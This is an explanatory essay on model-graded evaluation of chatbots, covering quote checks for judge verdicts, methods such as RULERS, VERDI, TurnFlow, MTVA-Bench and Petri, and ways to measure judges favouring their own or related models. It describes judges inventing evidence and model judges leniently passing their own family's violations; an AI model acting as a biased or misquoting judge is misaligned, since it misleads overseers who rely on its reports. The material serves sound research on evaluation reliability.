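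A retry lets the judge correct a copying error, but it also lets the judge search for another quote to justify a verdict it has already given. The evaluator should keep both answers. If the judge repeats its "yes" with a quote from a different part of the reply, an adjudicator should review the verdict even though the new quote matches.

It is better to record a void verdict as missing, rather than as "no", until somebody settles it, and to report how many are missing for each target. If void verdicts counted as "no", the same copying error would clear the target on a violation item but take a credit away on a credit item.

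### Exact and approximate matching

Exact matching can reject a quote when the judge finds the right passage but copies it inaccurately. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its RULERS method with student essays, one of which contains the misspellings "defineatly" and "Saegoing". The judge reproduced both, but a judge that corrected the spelling would have failed an exact match despite choosing the right sentence. Models may also drop a word or join two passages with an ellipsis.

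Approximate matching allows for such slips. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) accepts a quote if its words overlap with the source by at least 80%. But this rule can also accept serious misquotations. "You have to tell your sister" reverses the meaning of turn 8, yet all six of its words occur there, so it scores 100% if overlap means the share of the quote's words found in the source. This matters in a safety test, where a short negation often decides the verdict.

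Software built for other purposes suggests some ways around this. Instructor's *Citation Extraction with CitationMixin* describes an open-source library that confirms that quotes exist in the source and corrects them to the exact wording. An evaluator could do the same, but should then show the judge the corrected passage and ask again, because the verdict may have depended on the misquotation. *Document review & citations, end to end*, the documentation of a contract-review product, describes a sequence of tests that starts with a byte-for-byte comparison. The system records which test each quote passed and does not store quotes that fail them all. An evaluator could also use such a record to see which judges tend to misquote.

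Another option is to have software extract the quotes instead of letting the model copy them. Anthropic's citations feature does this, so every citation is guaranteed to point to a real passage. This prevents invented quotes, but a judge that gets the conversation wrong will still cite a real sentence, and there will be no failed match to reveal the error. RULERS requires both a sentence number and a quote that occurs word for word in that sentence. A mismatch between the two exposes some of the judge's mistakes.

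For quotes from the target's turns, exact matching after light normalisation seems the better default, because chatbots make few spelling mistakes and retrying takes little extra work. Approximate matching can then supply a hint for the retry ("the closest passage in turn 8 is ...") without determining whether the verdict stands.

### A real quote can be the wrong evidence

A match proves that the target wrote the words, but not that the judge understood them correctly in context or that they justify the verdict. Suppose the target had written to Dana, "Some people will tell you to keep this to yourself. Please don't." A judge could quote "tell you to keep this to yourself" as evidence that the target discouraged her from seeking help. The quote would match the right turn and speaker, even though the target had done the opposite. Requiring the judge to quote whole sentences, plus the one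 that follows, would catch some of these cases. The meaning of the real turn 8 is clear enough, but people can disagree about whether it counts as discouragement, and comparing text will not settle that.

Mishra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit in *MTVA-Bench* and also test beyond it. They evaluate the language models inside telephone agents on 490 scenarios with a simulated caller. One model judge applies rules written for the scenario, and another rates how the call went without knowing what the task was. Each judgement must cite the number of a real message or of a real action in the company's software. If a judge claims that the agent broke one of its instructions, it must also quote that instruction verbatim. Code rejects any answer that breaks these requirements and discards it if one retry also fails. The quote comes from the agent's instructions, not the call, so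 it stops the judge from inventing an instruction. The cited number shows only that the message or action exists.

To test whether the judges read the evidence correctly, Mishra and colleagues built nine pairs of calls. The calls in each pair differed in one planted fault, such as acting without the caller's consent or claiming success after an action had failed. The judges scored every call three times. For the four pairs about the task, all 36 labels were as intended. For the five pairs about the conversation, all 15 ratings of the faulty calls and 13 of the 15 ratings of the sound calls were as intended. However, the faults also shifted five of 12 ratings for qualities they were not meant to affect. Some of that is reasonable, since one mistake can damage a call in two ways, but it also means the judges did not always assess each quality separately.

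They then read 12 rule violations that the judge had reported outside the scored criteria and confirmed all 12. A judge that is wrong about one time in five could still produce that result. Mishra and colleagues point out that the audit was not blind and that no blinded human comparison has yet confirmed the judges' scores. Planted faults are also probably more obvious than those that arise on their own. So the probes show that the judges can respond to the right evidence, but not how often they do.

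Asking a judge for quotes may improve its reading even if nobody checks them. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source tool in which one model, the auditor, probes a target and a judge scores the transcript. The judge first quotes important passages, then uses them to write its summary and justification. Anthropic found that the judge invented far fewer details this way, though it gives no figures. The tool's viewer highlights the cited passages so readers can jump between them. In describing the judge, Anthropic doesn't mention a program that compares the quotes with the transcript, so it seems to leave that check to the reader. This matters because Anthropic has used the tool in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

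Petri's transcripts would also need a more careful quote check than Dana's. The auditor can rewind the conversation and try a different message, which leaves abandoned branches in the record. According to Petri's documentation, a judge can evaluate any view of the transcript, and the default view marks the branches. A program that searched the whole file could accept a quote from a reply the auditor had discarded before the target wrote the turn under review. The program should search only the branch the judge was scoring.

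### Whether false quotes predict wrong verdicts

If a judge that misquotes also tends to misjudge, a failed quote is a warning about the whole answer. The work on VERDI comes close to testing this. Qi and colleagues, who work at the job site Indeed, use judges that compare claims with a source, for example an AI-written statement about an applicant with the applicant's résumé. The judge writes out its reasoning, and a program extracts every quoted passage. If quote *i* has length *l*ᵢ, and *m*ᵢ is 1 when it matches the source and 0 when it does not, the *evidence grounding score* is

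EGS = Σ *m*ᵢ*l*ᵢ / Σ *l*ᵢ.

With one genuine quote of 12 words and one invented quote of four, the score is 12/16, or 0.75.

VERDI combines this score with two others and four surface features. *Step-verdict alignment* is the share of the judge's intermediate conclusions that agree with its final verdict, and *claim-level margin* is the share of individual claims that fall on the majority side. The surface features are the length of the reasoning and the numbers of hedging words, negations and quotes. A logistic regression turns all seven into a confidence score. Qi and colleagues evaluate the confidence score by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict receives a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the method's best result on public data was 0.91, for scientific claims checked against abstracts.

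They do not give an AUROC for evidence grounding alone, but they do compare different sets of features:

| Features | Indeed's data, GPT-4.1-mini | Indeed's data, GPT-5.4-mini | SummEval (summaries) | FEVER (general facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment only | 0.698 | 0.628 | 0.562 | 0.529 |
| Alignment, margin and grounding | 0.715 | 0.689 | 0.565 | 0.704 |
| Alignment and surface features | 0.834 | 0.740 | 0.645 | 0.751 |
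| All seven | 0.832 | 0.754 | 0.642 | 0.750 |

Adding margin and grounding to alignment helped a lot on FEVER but hardly at all on SummEval. Once the surface features were included, margin and grounding together added 0.014 in one column and nothing in the other three. Knowing whether the quotes are real therefore seems to add little to what the length and wording of the reasoning already show about a verdict. That would make sense if judges rarely invent quotes, because nearly every verdict would then have a grounding score close to 1.

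Many wrong verdicts also come with consistent reasoning. In 59% of the judge's errors on FEVER, at least 80% of the intermediate conclusions agreed with the verdict. Qi and colleagues attribute these errors to misread evidence and borderline claims, and think they can't be detected from the judge's written answer.

The combined confidence score is still useful for deciding which verdicts people should review. On three of Indeed's own criteria, it selected 18% to 23% of the verdicts, which contained 71% to 88% of the errors. These figures use the cut-off that worked best, so performance on new data would probably be somewhat worse.

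### Letting fixed rules decide

Another way to limit a judge's errors is to have it report what a reply contains and leave the verdict to a program. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this in 490 simulated conversations that test whether a chatbot keeps track of a user's changing requirements. In one scenario, a camera buyer mentions a maximum of $750 and later comes to like a camera that costs $899. A language model extracts the relevant facts from the chatbot's final reply and is told not to decide whether the reply passes. Fixed rules for that scenario then fail any reply that recommends a camera over the limit.

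Chen and colleagues describe extracting a verbatim quote for only one of their five kinds of scenario, "goal shift", in which the user starts to carry out a plan with unresolved problems. The extracting model labels the chatbot's reply as blocking or allowing the plan and copies the passage that gives the reason.

When three models were used as extractors, each pair led to the same verdict in 92% to 96% of 588 cases. Their verdicts matched people's in 88% to 90% of a sample of 50. With so few cases, the true rate behind the 88% could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 94%. Still, if the models share some misreadings, we would expect them to agree with one another more than with people, as they did here. Chen and colleagues had also removed scenarios whose verdicts changed when they repeated the judging 15 times, so the remaining set is more stable than fresh conversations would be.

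TurnFlow scores only the last reply, but the same division of labour would work for single turns. To decide whether turn 8 discourages Dana from seeking help, an evaluator could ask whether the target mentions another person, tells her that she need not talk to that person, and offers itself instead. A rule would then combine the answers. People would still have to agree on the rule, but they could argue about it once, before scoring, rather than for each transcript.

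### RULERS

RULERS combines a fixed checklist, checked quotes and a correction to the final scores. Hong and colleagues also measured what each part contributed, so their results are the most direct evidence on whether quotes improve scoring.

In the first stage, a language model converts a written marking guide into a set of traits, 20 checklist items, descriptions of the score levels and rules for evidence. The program stores these with a hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone edits them, and uses them unchanged for every text in the task. The conversion varies between runs. When Hong and colleagues converted the guide for summaries three times, the number of items calling for a sentence-level quote averaged 11.7 out of 20, with a standard deviation of 7.2. Reusing the stored version keeps the checklist from changing during an evaluation, but doesn't correct a poor conversion.

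In the second stage, the judge gives each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present). If trait *k* has *N*ₖ items with scores *d*ⱼ, its average is

μₖ = Σ *d*ⱼ / (2*N*ₖ),

which the program stretches to the trait's scale and rounds. Five items scored 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 give 6/10, or 4 on a scale from 1 to 6.

The judge quotes from one sentence to support a specific claim or grammatical error, and quotes a passage from a paragraph to support a judgement about organisation. For tone or overall flow, it writes a short diagnosis with supporting passages. If a judgement does not rest on any particular passage, the judge lowers its confidence or flags the text for human review. A program checks each quote against the sentence or paragraph that the judge cited. In the procedure above, a failed quote voids the answer. Here the answer stands, and the number of invalid quotes can become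 one of the signals for the third stage.

That third stage, *calibration*, uses up to 200 texts that people have already scored. A regression combines the trait scores and other signals into a single number *z*, and the program then finds the human score at the same rank:

ŷ = *F*_Y⁻¹(*F*_Z(*z*)), rounded to a valid score.

Here *F*_Z is the share of calibration texts whose number is at most *z*, and *F*_Y is the same for the human scores. If a text's number is higher than 80% of those in the calibration set, the text gets the score at the 80th percentile of the human scores. This corrects for a judge that is consistently harsh or lenient.

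Hong and colleagues tested the method on 7,421 argumentative essays (ASAP 2.0), 1,038 summaries (SummHF), 1,979 essays by learners of English (DREsS) and 611 short texts generated from structured data (WebNLG). The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The measure was quadratic weighted kappa, a form of kappa in which a disagreement of two points counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. Averaged over the four judges, agreement with human scores was:

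| | Single holistic score | CheckEval | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| SummHF | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| DREsS | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| WebNLG | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Comparing the first two columns provides an independent test of CheckEval. The checklist beat the holistic score in nine of the 16 combinations of judge and dataset, but in none of the four that used DREsS. When Hong and colleagues calibrated both methods with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the results were within 0.03 of each other on every dataset. Some of the original gap, whichever method was ahead, therefore came from how the methods used the scale rather than how well they separated good texts from bad.

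RULERS kept a large lead on the essays after that correction (0.71 against 0.55 for CheckEval on ASAP 2.0, and 0.53 against 0.33 on DREsS), while its lead on SummHF shrank to 0.01. In the worked example for ASAP 2.0, however, RULERS also gives the regression the essay's length, whereas the competing methods give it only their final scores. Longer essays tend to earn higher marks, so length may account for part of the lead.

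To isolate the contribution of each stage, Hong and colleagues removed them one at a time, again with GPT-4o-mini. The table shows agreement with its standard error:

| | Complete | No locked checklist | No evidence | No matching to human ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 0.708 ± 0.006 | 0.677 ± 0.045 | 0.683 ± 0.041 | 0.657 ± 0.060 |
| SummHF | 0.398 ± 0.031 | 0.341 ± 0.031 | 0.374 ± 0.026 | 0.340 ± 0.021 |
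| DREsS | 0.529 ± 0.020 | 0.506 ± 0.023 | 0.509 ± 0.022 | 0.491 ± 0.023 |
| WebNLG | 0.614 ± 0.029 | 0.548 ± 0.041 | 0.561 ± 0.032 | 0.504 ± 0.019 |

Removing the evidence lowered agreement on all four datasets, but no single drop is much larger than its standard error, assuming the two versions' errors are independent. Four drops out of four is suggestive, but it would happen by chance one time in 16 if rises and drops were equally likely. In every row, removing the evidence also lowered agreement less than removing either of the other stages.

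The experiment removed both the request for quotes and the check on them, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from making the judge look for evidence and how much came from catching invented evidence. The items also have three possible answers, and none of the texts is a dialogue. The results therefore give modest support for asking for quotes when scoring simulated conversations, but almost no support for expecting any particular gain in accuracy. The whole method used 2.5 to 3.8 times as many tokens as CheckEval.

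Checking quotes is still worthwhile because a person can resolve a dispute in seconds when the disputed words are on the screen.

### Settling what the check cannot

Suppose a set of 1,000 target turns contains 50 violations of one item. The judge flags 45 of them, along with 40 turns that don't violate it. The check rejects 28 of the 85 quotes, 25 from false flags and three from real violations that the judge quoted badly. The table below also shows what a perfect adjudicator could add.

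| | Real violations flagged | Innocent turns flagged | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 45 | 40 | 53% | 90% |
| Check voids 28 flags | 42 | 15 | 74% | 84% |
| Adjudicator reviews the 28 | 45 | 15 | 75% | 90% |
| Adjudicator reviews all 85 | 45 | 0 | 100% | 90% |

The check alone raises precision from 53% to 74%, but it loses three real violations, so sensitivity falls from 90% to 84%. Reviewing the 28 rejected flags recovers those three. A failed quote should therefore lead to a retry and a review, at least on items where a miss is serious. The 15 remaining false flags have genuine quotes, so someone has to read them to remove them. These figures are invented, and they assume that most false flags come with false quotes. If a judge quotes accurately and errs mainly in interpretation, the check will remove far fewer false flags.

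Some of the remaining false flags may record a real fault in the wrong category. Anthropic noticed that Petri's judge sometimes marked a transcript as misaligned, against its instructions, because it had found something else worth reporting. Adding categories such as "disappointing behavior" sometimes helped. MTVA-Bench lets its scenario judge report up to five violations that no criterion covers, and leaves them out of the score. The judge reported between 162 and 1,051 of these for each of seven models. A per-turn checklist could easily include a similar box for "other concerns".

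Adjudicators need enough material to check that the quote exists, that it means what the judge thinks, and that it supports the verdict. They should see the item's wording with any guidance, the full cited turn with the quote highlighted, and the conversation up to that point. Later turns should stay hidden, for the same reason that the judge does not see them. The target's name should also be hidden. The adjudicator then upholds the verdict, overturns it, or marks the item as ambiguous. Dana's turn 8 could well be marked ambiguous, and the evaluator needs a rule for such cases before scoring starts. If an item is repeatedly marked ambiguous, its wording needs revising in the next version.

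The queue should contain every verdict that failed twice, every disagreement between judges and every flag on an item serious enough to fail a conversation by itself. It should also include a random sample of flags whose quotes matched, to measure how often a real quote is used to support a wrong verdict. If the adjudicator is a model, its relation to the judge and the target also matters, as later comparisons of judges from different families show.

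### A "no" has nothing to quote

In the invented case, five violations remain undetected in every row of the table. The judge answered "no" to them, so there was no quote to check and nothing for the adjudicator to review. A quote check tests only claims that something is present, so it does not catch what the judge overlooks.

Reviewing only the flags can therefore only lower the violation count. Even after an adjudicator has corrected all 85, the evaluator reports 45 violations when there are 50. The quote requirement may widen that gap, because a "yes" now takes the judge more work than a "no". This favours the target on violation items but works against it on credit items, where the judge must now find evidence before awarding a credit. The published code in LabRAI's *Rulers* has this second bias, because it requires a minimum number of verbatim quotes for a high score but not for a low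 one.

VERDI's grounding score has the same problem. In an invented example in the paper, the judge correctly reports that a résumé doesn't mention leading a team of 12. This lowers its grounding score to 2/3, because the résumé contains evidence for the other two claims but nothing to quote for this one.

One remedy is to require the judge, whenever it answers "no" to a violation item, to quote the passage that comes closest to a violation and explain in a sentence why it falls short. The program can check this quote like any other. For Dana's chat, the passage would almost certainly be turn 8, and a reviewer who disagreed with the judge would find it at once. If the judge instead quoted a harmless line from turn 2, the reviewer would know that it had missed or ignored turn 8. The quote doesn't prove that there is no violation, but it shows whether the judge considered the right part of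 the text.

Two of the methods above have similar requirements. MTVA-Bench requires a citation for every applicable judgement, favourable or not. RULERS has the judge explain why each trait did not deserve a score one level higher or lower. Neither study tested how many misses this prevents. The requirement could also cause false positives, since a judge told to look for the worst passage may begin to see violations in ordinary replies. An evaluator should compare false-positive rates with and without the requirement before adopting it. To save tokens, the judge can supply one candidate quote per item for the whole conversation. With eight items and 12 scored turns, that means at most eight extra quotes instead of as many as 96.

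When the target leaves something out, the judge can quote the user's statement that called for it. For example, Dana's statement in turn 5 that her family would be better off without her shows that the target should have asked about self-harm at turn 6. If the judge must quote that statement, the program can check the quote against the user's turns, and the adjudicator only has to read a short reply to see whether the target asked. This requirement also guards against a wrong "not applicable" verdict. In MTVA-Bench, code decides whether a criterion applies whenever the scenario or the record of actions settles the matter, and the judge has to accept the result.

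Finally, people can read some of the "no" answers. A random sample is inefficient when violations are rare. In the invented case, five of the 915 "no" answers are wrong, and a reviewer who read 100 at random would have a 56% chance of finding none. Starting with the turns that have the most worrying nearest candidates should find more. So should using a second judge to search only the turns that the first one passed. A small random sample is still necessary to estimate how many violations both have missed.

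This gap matters most if the judge is biased toward the target. To give undeserved credit, the judge has to supply a quote that somebody can read and reject, but it can overlook a violation by answering "no", which requires no quote.

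## What it means for a judge to favour its own family

A judge is lenient if it misses violations like the one in turn 8 of Dana's chat in every chatbot's replies. If it misses them mainly in its own text, it shows *self-preference*. *Family preference* is the same favour towards other models in the judge's family, meaning models from one developer's line that share architecture, training data or ancestry. Favour is only the part of a score that remains after accounting for the quality of the text and the judge's general leniency.

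A judge that correctly prefers better work is therefore not biased. *Self-recognition*, the ability to tell one's own text from another model's, isn't a bias either. A judge can recognise its own reply and still score it fairly, and it can favour a reply for its familiar style without recognising the source.

Suppose two judges, one from family A and one from family B, answer the same checklist about the same stored conversations with two targets, one from each family. People also answer the checklist.

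| Verdicts in the target's favour | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90% | 84% |
| Judge A | 97% | 87% |
| Judge B | 88% | 84% |

If the people are right, target A is six points better than target B. These invented figures assume that judge A is three points too lenient towards both targets and gives its relative another four. Judge B is two points too strict and gives its relative two points extra. In symbols, judge *j* gives target *t* the score

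*S*(*j*, *t*) = *q*(*t*) + *l*(*j*) + *f*(*j*) if the two are related, and *q*(*t*) + *l*(*j*) if they are not,

where *q* is quality, *l* is leniency and *f* is favour. An evaluator sees only the scores and has to work out *f*. Favour is always relative, though. Judge A's scores would be the same if it were seven points too lenient and took four points off target B for being a rival.

### The raw difference

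The simplest measure compares the judge's score for its own side with its score for the other side:

*S*(A, A) − *S*(A, B) = *q*(A) − *q*(B) + *f*(A).

The same judge gave both scores, so its leniency cancels out, but the difference in quality remains. Target A earned six of the ten points in judge A's gap. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), an early and influential study of self-preference, used a measure of this kind. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a measure can count a strong model's better work as bias.

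### Comparison with gold judgments

An independent estimate of quality solves that problem. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had judges choose between their own reply and another model's. Let δ be the true difference in quality between the replies and *b* the judge's bias towards its own. The judge picks its own reply with probability σ(δ + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, and an unbiased judge would pick it with probability σ(δ). The measure, called the DBG score, is the average gap between the two:

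DBG = E[σ(δ + *b*) − σ(δ)].

The unbiased "gold" verdict came from a vote among GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, none of which was under test. In one comparison, the gold verdict favoured Qwen2.5-72B's replies over Llama-3.1-70B's 54.5% of the time. Qwen, acting as judge, favoured its own replies 52.3% of the time, so it slightly underrated them by the gold standard. Without the gold figure, Qwen's verdicts would have looked like self-preference, because the Llama judge favoured Qwen's replies only 50.0% of the time.

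The gold verdicts are uncertain. On 100 pairs of replies, people preferred the larger of two Llama models 63% of the time and the gold judges 66%, but the people and the judges chose the same winner in only 74 pairs. Chance would produce agreement on about 54, so Cohen's kappa is about 0.43. Any preference that the three gold judges share with one another but not with people will also appear as bias in the judge under test.

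A judge that must pick a winner can't be lenient, but one that rates replies or answers a checklist can, and subtracting the human score from its score would leave that leniency in the result. For judge A the difference is 97 − 90 = 7 points, of which only four are favour. For judge B it is 84 − 84 = 0, because its strictness cancels the two points of favour it gives its relative.

### Regression on human ratings

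Both corrections can go into one equation, which is what Spiliopoulou and colleagues did. They model judge *j*'s score for a reply as

score = α + δⱼ + βⱼ*H* + γⱼ(own reply) + λ(relative's reply) + η + error.

Here *H* is the average human rating, α is a constant, δⱼ is the judge's leniency, and βⱼ measures how closely its scores follow the human ones. The bracketed terms equal 1 when they apply and 0 otherwise, so γⱼ is the judge's preference for its own replies and λ is its preference for those of other models in its family. The constant η allows for differences between the qualities being rated. For example, when βⱼ is 0.8, γⱼ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero, the judge scores a reply with a human rating of 0.5 at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 if another model wrote it, and at 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65 if the judge wrote it.

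They fitted the equation to replies from nine models (three Claude, two GPT, two Llama 3 and two Mistral) to 596 prompts. Each prompt was an open-ended question or a request to summarise a news article. Three trained people rated every reply on completeness, conciseness, logical robustness, logical correctness, helpfulness and faithfulness. All nine models also judged the replies.

The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own replies. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet barely overrated theirs, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own, especially for faithfulness. Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models in their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small in absolute terms, but average scores mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.0, so a bias of about 0.02 was as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

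The main weakness is the human ratings. Krippendorff's alpha for the three raters averaged only 0.28, although all three gave the same rating 81% of the time. Noisy ratings make βⱼ too small, so the equation removes only part of any real difference in quality. A judge whose own replies are unusually good will therefore seem to favour them. That might explain some of the result for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the stronger models. It is a poor explanation for GPT-3.5 Turbo's self-preference, or for the extra credit Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the much older Claude 2.

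Spiliopoulou and colleagues also replaced the human ratings with those of model judges from an excluded family, controlled for the length of replies and removed the weakest models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favoured themselves, and judges from the Claude and GPT families still favoured models from their own family. None of these checks rules out that judges reward some feature of style that people don't.

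### Comparing judges instead of targets

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) avoids expensive human ratings by estimating family preference from the judges' verdicts alone, with every judge scoring every family. The four families were Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, all open-weight. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared all six pairings of the families' replies in both orders, giving 9,312 judgments (194 × 6 × 2 × 4). No judge scored its own text, so the experiment measures family preference rather than self-preference.

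Let *P*(*j*, *c*) be the average support that judge *j* gives family *c*, with 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie or for verdicts that change with the order. It has three parts:

*P*(*j*, *c*) = 0.5 + *b*(*c*) + γ(*j*, *c*).

*b*(*c*) is how far family *c*'s support from all judges exceeds the average, and γ(*j*, *c*) is how far judge *j* departs from that pattern for family *c*. There is no leniency term because each comparison splits exactly one point. The *b* terms sum to zero over the four families, and the γ terms sum to zero both over the families for each judge and over the judges for each family.

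The obvious way to find family *f*'s bias is to take its own judge and compare the support for *f* with the average support for the other three families. Since *b* and γ each sum to zero over the families, that average is 0.5 − [*b*(*f*) + γ(*f*, *f*)]/3. The difference is

within one judge: (4/3)[*b*(*f*) + γ(*f*, *f*)],

which still contains *b*(*f*). A strong family will make its judge look biased, while a weak family can hide its judge's bias.

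Awuni and colleagues therefore keep the family fixed and change the judge. They compare the support *f* receives from its own judge with the average it receives from the other three. Now *b*(*f*) is in every term and cancels. The other judges' γ terms for *f* average −γ(*f*, *f*)/3, so the difference, which they call the lift, is

between judges: (4/3)γ(*f*, *f*).

The table gives both measures. The within-judge column follows from the support figures, because each judge's four averages must add up to 2.

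| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from other judges | Within one judge | Between judges (lift) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

Qwen and Yi have the same corrected lift, although the within-judge figures make the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge look fair. Across the four families, the within-judge figures correlate strongly (0.95) with ability, which Awuni and colleagues estimate from the results of all the comparisons. The corrected lifts range from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points and do not rise with ability (correlation −0.24). Their average is 6.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 8.4.

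The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. It was positive in all 72 variants of the analysis, but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points, and dropping the Qwen judge almost halved the average to 3.7. The judges also chose differently on 55.4% of pairs when the order changed. Those pairs count as ties, which probably makes the measured effect smaller.

As a further check on quality, two people labelled a sample of the pairs without knowing which models had written them. On 248 pairs where they agreed, adding their verdicts to a regression barely changed the family effect (0.370 before, 0.382 after). Their agreement on the full sample was moderate (kappa 0.48), so this check could have missed subtler differences in quality.

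The lift is also not purely the work of the family's own judge. When one reply must win, a judge can favour its relatives only by taking support from everyone else. Suppose each judge *j* raises its own family's support by *g*(*j*) and takes that amount equally from the other three. The lift for family *f* is then

*g*(*f*) + (1/9) × (the sum of *g* for the other three judges).

Each of those three judges lowers *f* by a third of the favour it gives its own family, and the lift includes the average of these three reductions. If all four judges are equally biased, the average lift of 6.7 points corresponds to about five points of favour per judge. Solving the equations for each family separately gives the Llama judge about 1.3 points of favour, compared with a lift of 3.4.

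### Two judges and two families

With only two families, this mixing is at its worst. It also affects checklists, where Pombal and colleagues found that family preference persists. The natural calculation is a *difference-in-differences*, which takes the gap between the two targets under judge A and subtracts the same gap under judge B:

[*S*(A, A) − *S*(A, B)] − [*S*(B, A) − *S*(B, B)].

Leniency cancels inside each bracket, which leaves

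[*q*(A) − *q*(B) + *f*(A)] − [*q*(A) − *q*(B) − *f*(B)] = *f*(A) + *f*(B).

The quality gap cancels too. Judge B's favour narrows target A's lead, so it has a minus sign inside its bracket, and subtracting the bracket turns it into a plus. In the invented example, target A leads by ten points under judge A and by four under judge B. The difference is six points, which is judge A's favour of four points plus judge B's favour of two.

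The judges' scores alone don't show how many of those six points come from each judge. If target A were really four points better, judge B would be impartial and all six would come from judge A; if it were ten points better, all six would come from judge B. Any split in between fits the scores equally well, so it would be wrong to report that judge A inflates its relative by six points, or to attribute three points to each judge.

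An outside measure of the quality gap shows how much each judge favours its relative. People put target A six points ahead, so judge A, with its ten-point gap, favours its relative by four points, and judge B, with its four-point gap, favours its own by two. A third judge from another family could also provide this measure if it favoured neither target. A total of zero across the two judges doesn't show that both are unbiased, because one may favour its relative by as much as the other marks its relative down. This is possible, since Llama 3 8B scores its own replies harshly.

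Scoring the same stored transcripts with both judges makes the estimate more precise, since a target's lucky run of easy conversations affects both brackets equally. But the subtraction removes a judge's leniency only if the leniency adds the same number of points to each target, and near 100% a lenient judge has little room to add any. The result also includes differences in taste. If judge A rewards long, structured replies and family A tends to write them, the formula counts that as favour, even if people would value the structure too.

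### The sceptical case

A judge that can't tell good replies from bad ones may also look biased. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this accounts for most of the self-preference in earlier studies. Those studies typically look at questions where the judge's own answer was worse than the alternative and count how often the judge picks it anyway. The judge failed these questions itself, so it may be unsure which answer is right. If it guesses, it will pick its own bad answer half the time, and it would pick anyone else's bad answer just as often.

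Their test supplies the missing comparison. Suppose the judge's own answer *o* to question *x* is worse than a reference answer *r*. They find another model's answer *k* to the same question that is also worse than *r*, and ask the judge to compare that with *r* too. If *s* is the probability that the judge votes against *r*, then the excess preference is

Δ = *s*(*x*, *o*, *r*) − *s*(*x*, *k*, *r*).

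The average of Δ over all such questions should be zero if the judge is merely unsure, and positive if it favours itself. A paired *t*-test shows whether the average is larger than chance would explain.

Chen and colleagues published replies and gold verdicts that show how much this matters. In their experiment, the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) had a DBG score of 41.7%, while the 14-billion version scored 2.1%, which suggests that small judges are far more biased. The table below makes the same kind of comparison, with Llama-3.1-70B as the reference. The middle column can be calculated from the other two.

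| Qwen2.5 judge | Votes for its own inferior reply | Votes for another model's inferior reply | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 35.8% | 32.5% | 3.3 |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

The smallest judge was in effect choosing at random between two replies. If the gold judges preferred its replies about 8% of the time, random choice would give it a DBG score of about 42% without any favouritism. The largest judge in the table made far fewer mistakes, but it was more than twice as likely to make one when the inferior reply was its own. Comparing the scores with this baseline therefore reverses the earlier conclusion about size.

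Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies, using 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 evaluation pairs. On average, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods had measured. In 44% of the experiments the excess was zero or negative, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The lay summary on the conference's page for *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* wrongly describes the bias as absent from 89.6% of reported instances, confusing the size of the effect with the number of cases.

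The excess remained large in some cases. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it was 19.3 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 23.3 for Llama-3.3-70B. On maths problems the average excess was almost zero, though Qwen2.5-72B still had an excess of 20 points. Asking judges to reason before answering did not reliably reduce the excess, and often increased it for Qwen models.

The summaries from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng's study produced the most striking reversal. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own inferior summaries than for other models' inferior summaries. This result needs some caution because the gold verdicts came from GPT-5, a relative of both judges. If GPT-5 favours GPT summaries, the ones it still marked as inferior may have been especially poor, and the two judges would have been right to reject them. GPT-4 was also compared with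 newer models, such as Llama-3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3, whose losing summaries may have been better than its own.

That doubt applies to the whole method, because two answers can both be worse than the reference without being equally bad. The method could also exaggerate the excess for a strong judge, whose few losses may be narrow. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge the problem and offer some reassurance. The judges' overall success rates correlated at 0.85 with those of the models chosen for comparison, and using only models of similar ability led to the same conclusions, with larger errors. The test shows convincingly that much of the earlier evidence could come from guessing, but its estimate of how much favouritism remains is less certain.

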